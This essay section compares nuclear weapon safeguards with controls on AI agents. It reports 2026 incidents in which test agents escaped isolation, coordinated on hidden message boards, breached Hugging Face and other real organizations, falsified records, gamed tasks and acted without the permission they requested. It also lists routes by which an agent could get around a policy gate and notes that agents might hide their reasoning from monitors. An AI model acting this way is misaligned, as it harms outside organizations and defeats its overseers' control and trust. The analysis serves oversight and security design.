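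An intruder can also take over a network quickly. If the intruder starts with one machine and doubles the number of infected machines every five minutes, all 400 will be infected in about 43 minutes. A three-minute delay for review would do limited harm, but after a backlog of several hours, approval would be pointless because every machine would already be infected.

The opposing view is that designers have some control over how quickly they will have to decide. In 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara rejected a satellite warning system, partly because, according to Burr, stronger missile silos made early warning less important. Missiles that can survive an attack do not have to be launched before it arrives. Even so, by 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch on warning.

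A base can similarly gain time by dividing its network into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. This costs money and makes daily work less convenient, but it lets officers think before they order a cutoff. The Tornado case also supports waiting, since a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft.

### Holding actions and their weakness

One compromise is to let agents take reversible holding actions immediately while people decide on the rest. Under the example grant, the agent can slow the outside links while two officers consider cutting them. If an intruder is copying a gigabyte of files a minute and the officers take ten minutes to decide, slowing the copying to a tenth of that rate reduces the loss from ten gigabytes to one.

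An intruder who knows about the wait can plan around it, perhaps by copying the most valuable files first or erasing machines before the officers have finished reading. Repeated false alarms could use up the agent's two slowdowns or lead the officers to dismiss its requests. The intruder might even want to trigger the holding action, if the base needed its full connection at that moment.

A holding action is useful only if it lasts longer than the decision takes. The Air Force tested how many bombers received the "go" word. A base could similarly hold unannounced drills at three in the morning to time how long two officers take to read and sign a cutoff. If they take 20 minutes and the slowdown lasts 15, the base needs a longer slowdown or a faster way to reach the officers.

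Some attacks will still be over before anyone can approve a response. Like Eisenhower, the commander must therefore either authorize the cutoff in advance under narrow conditions or accept that approval may come too late. A base whose aircraft depend on outside links should probably require human approval, because an intruder who could fake the conditions could make the agent cut off the base. A site that stores secret files and can work for a day without outside links might reasonably authorize the cutoff in advance.

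## What changes when the controlled system can seek other routes?

An AI agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to reach its goal, whereas a warhead does not try to open its own lock. People who approve an agent's actions, either one at a time or in advance, usually have a particular method in mind, but the agent may produce the same effect by a route that no control covers. In 2026, agents under test went beyond what their testers had permitted and broke into the systems of real organizations. Several of these tests ran with safeguards switched off, and some of the breaches depended on human mistakes, so it is debatable whether better locks would have been enough.

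### The opponent behind the lock

Nuclear controls account for an intelligent opponent. Kennedy's advisers worried about deranged officers and foreign armies, and the guards, codes and delay times all assume that someone may attack the lock. But that opponent is separate from the weapon, so guards can keep the two apart. An AI agent is both the controlled system and the possible opponent, and it needs network access to be useful.

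Suppose the network agent concludes that only cutting off the base will contain an intruder, and the policy gate blocks the action. The agent could isolate the two gateways one after the other, alter the inventory that the gate relies on, or hand the job to another agent with wider permissions. It could also write to an administrator and argue for unplugging the cable, which would not use any of its authority over the network. Designers can block any route they think of, but the agent can get around the gate if they miss one.

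The number of routes depends on what the agent can do. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much control people hand over in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses tools and decides when to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that developers should not build the highest one. With only its three tools, the network agent is one level below the top. If its operators also let it write and run scripts, nobody could list everything it might do.

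### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could run code because OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Each had to break into a piece of practice software through one specified weakness. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

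The agents crossed two boundaries, one meant to keep them apart and one meant to keep them off the internet. Both boundaries depended on the same internal service, which agents used to fetch software packages. The service did not separate its users' activity, so agents with permission to install packages could also communicate with each other, though nobody had given them permission to do so. It also had flaws that let agents reach the internet.

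OpenAI had received warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on the service, using a login that the company had issued to many workloads. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised them that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI replaced the service, withdrew the shared login from new workloads and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and another way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

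In early July, OpenAI's staff closed the routes they knew about, and the agents found new ones almost at once. An engineer who replaces a faulty safety switch in a warhead does not have to worry that the warhead will look for a way around the new one.

The agents' instructions allowed only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. The test's creators estimate that this made 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that a checker would read their records and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the checker worked. OpenAI was not using such a checker, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

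Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server" and not Hugging Face's systems. Another continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few showed restraint. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some saw no way to reach anyone, and others reported problems to the message board instead. Unlike members of a two-person team, these agents had no duty to report wrong acts and no obvious way to do so.

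The agents developed their own controls. They used holds and vetoes to avoid interfering with each other's work, and at least 19 of them published keys so that others could verify who had sent an order, although one agent accepted a signed message without checking the signature. Authentication can therefore help an unauthorized group coordinate, just as it can help an authorized one.

These findings are limited because the investigators had six days on site and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

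### Tests with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment. The models could therefore cross from the simulated network to the real one without defeating an access control.

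The three models behaved differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that it was inside a real system and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected early that it was on the real internet and noted that its plan would be unacceptable if so. It dismissed this suspicion, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment. It then published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model broke into one company and stopped when it realized that the company was real. Anthropic considers this pattern encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

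The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left an internet connection open to make its tests more realistic. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to OpenAI, AISI had authorized attacks only on a simulated network but had not explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. There was also no technical limit on which outside addresses the agents could contact.

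In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code. Scientific American reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that network traffic monitoring revealed the problem. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, summarizes an account of independent tests of a newer OpenAI model. The account appears in OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model. In the tests, which used simulated targets, Astra attempted attacks on people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it. These results weaken the hope that newer models will restrain themselves.

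| Test | Boundary that agents crossed | Missing permission or separation | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | From isolated test environments to each other, the internet and Hugging Face | Separation between users of a shared service, and a second barrier to the internet | Hugging Face cut off access |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | From a simulated network to three real organizations | A closed connection, and stated limits on targets | One model stopped itself; a review found the breaches later |
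| AISI, 122 runs | From a simulated network to real people and organizations | Clear rules for internet use, and a limit on outside addresses | A maintainer refused, and monitoring raised an alarm |
| Independent tests of Astra | From asking permission to acting without it | A gate that held each action until someone approved it | The targets were simulated |

### Copies, custody and punishment

Even an agent that never looks for another route differs from a warhead because people can easily copy it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. Copies tend to share errors, and they also multiply the attempts to get around a control. If each of 10,000 agents has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past a control, the chance that at least one succeeds is about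 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). If the agents can communicate, all of them may then be able to use that method, whereas a failed lock on one warhead does not help open the others. A single agent started the main message board at OpenAI, and three hours after its first message, 53 agents were posting there.

Copying also makes custody harder. An inventory will reveal that a stolen warhead is missing, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The owner can also lose track of legitimate copies, as OpenAI did with the version it missed in its July shutdown.

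A behavior can outlast the files and accounts connected with it. OpenAI erased the first message board on July 6, but copies of the research model behind most of the attack soon built another. OpenAI had trained that model while agents were using such a board. Checking a list of machines and logins would not have revealed the model's tendency to build one.

Punishment is also less useful against an agent. Officers know that they can lose their careers or their freedom for misconduct, and Major Hering lost his career for asking a question. An agent has no career, and the threat of ending its run may not deter it. In July, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results might help others. One agent hesitated but gave in after another urged it to keep its commitment.

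The closest thing to a threat of punishment in the test was a warning that agents would fail if they used other methods. The agents believed it, but many responded by trying to disguise their cheating. Investigators found falsified entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the agents' records. People react this way too. At Malmstrom, fear of failure led officers to hide their weaknesses.

Developers can correct a model's behavior through training, but this changes later copies rather than deterring the one that is running. Training can also reinforce unwanted behavior. OpenAI found that it had rewarded agents when they completed tasks by exploiting their environment, and that they did this more often as one training run progressed.

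### Would stricter practice have been enough?

Stricter practice would probably have been enough for the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. Closing the connection would have kept Claude away from the three companies, and a short list of permitted addresses would have prevented much of what happened at AISI. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior fits what people intend. Simon Willison, a software developer, thought AISI's result was "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the disabled safeguards. An independent check before each run, like the final check that no real warhead is present in a flight test, could have found both open connections.

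Stricter practice might also have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A nuclear unit that finds a broken seal must investigate before anyone relies on the equipment again. OpenAI's responders found similar evidence on June 27 and let the run continue. The company estimates that the monitor it now uses, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from one of its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

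These are the company's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough with many agents. If it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent can share what it finds.

The other interpretation is that locks designed for passive objects will eventually fail to contain capable agents. OpenAI's agents found and exploited flaws that nobody had known about, rather than simply using a connection that had been left open. No inspector's checklist could have included those flaws. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. One of the METR investigators, giving a personal view in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this kind of unsanctioned action "genie behavior",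 which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted.

The record supports stricter practice, but only if it includes people who watch the agents and stop them. Delaying a thief is enough only if guards are on their way. In July, the barriers delayed the agents, but nobody intervened for days. The barriers also need new tests each time the model improves. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its defenses continuously, and to use several independent controls so that breaking one does not compromise the others.

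None of these cases gives a failure rate for the network agent. Their rates range from about one in 23,500 (six runs in 141,006) to about one in 12 (10 in 122), probably because the tasks and the access to the internet differed. All of these agents also had instructions to attack something, which a defensive agent would not have. But even at the lower rate, an organization that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would expect a breach about every three and a half weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

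### The insider comparison

An agent is more like a nuclear insider, a trusted person who misuses authorized access, than a warhead. Agents and insiders both need real access to do their jobs, learn how the controls work, and can look for gaps or recruit others. The Polaris reviewers asked what a crew member could do with everything he knew. Designers should ask the same about an agent and assume that it will read every file and use every login it can reach.

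Several nuclear rules for people therefore carry over better than the locks. Officials continue to evaluate staff after certifying them, and they keep anyone who knows how to bypass a weapon's protections off teams that could reach one. Similar rules for the network agent would mean monitoring it throughout its service and denying it access to the gate's source code and refusal records. The agent would also need an easy way to report another agent's behavior to a person.

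The comparison with an insider fits the Hugging Face agents best, since they knew they were outside their task, recruited each other and told nobody in charge. It fits Anthropic's models less well. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that its targets were part of an exercise, much as the crews at Minot believed their missiles carried no warheads. Screening for loyalty would not catch this kind of mistake, but a clear and accurate description of the test might have prevented it.

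The comparison also fails because personnel screening assumes that traitors are rare and that each has to find willing partners. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Employing nineteen honest guards can limit the damage from one corrupt guard, but not if all twenty share the same weakness.

Supervisors watch people for debt, illness and grievances. An agent has none of these, but unlike an officer, it often writes out its reasoning. In July, the agents openly described their attempts at deception in their reasoning and seemed to think the checker would not read it. A monitor that reads this reasoning can sometimes catch a plan before the agent acts. Agents that expect such a monitor might write less candidly, especially if developers penalize them in training for what they write.
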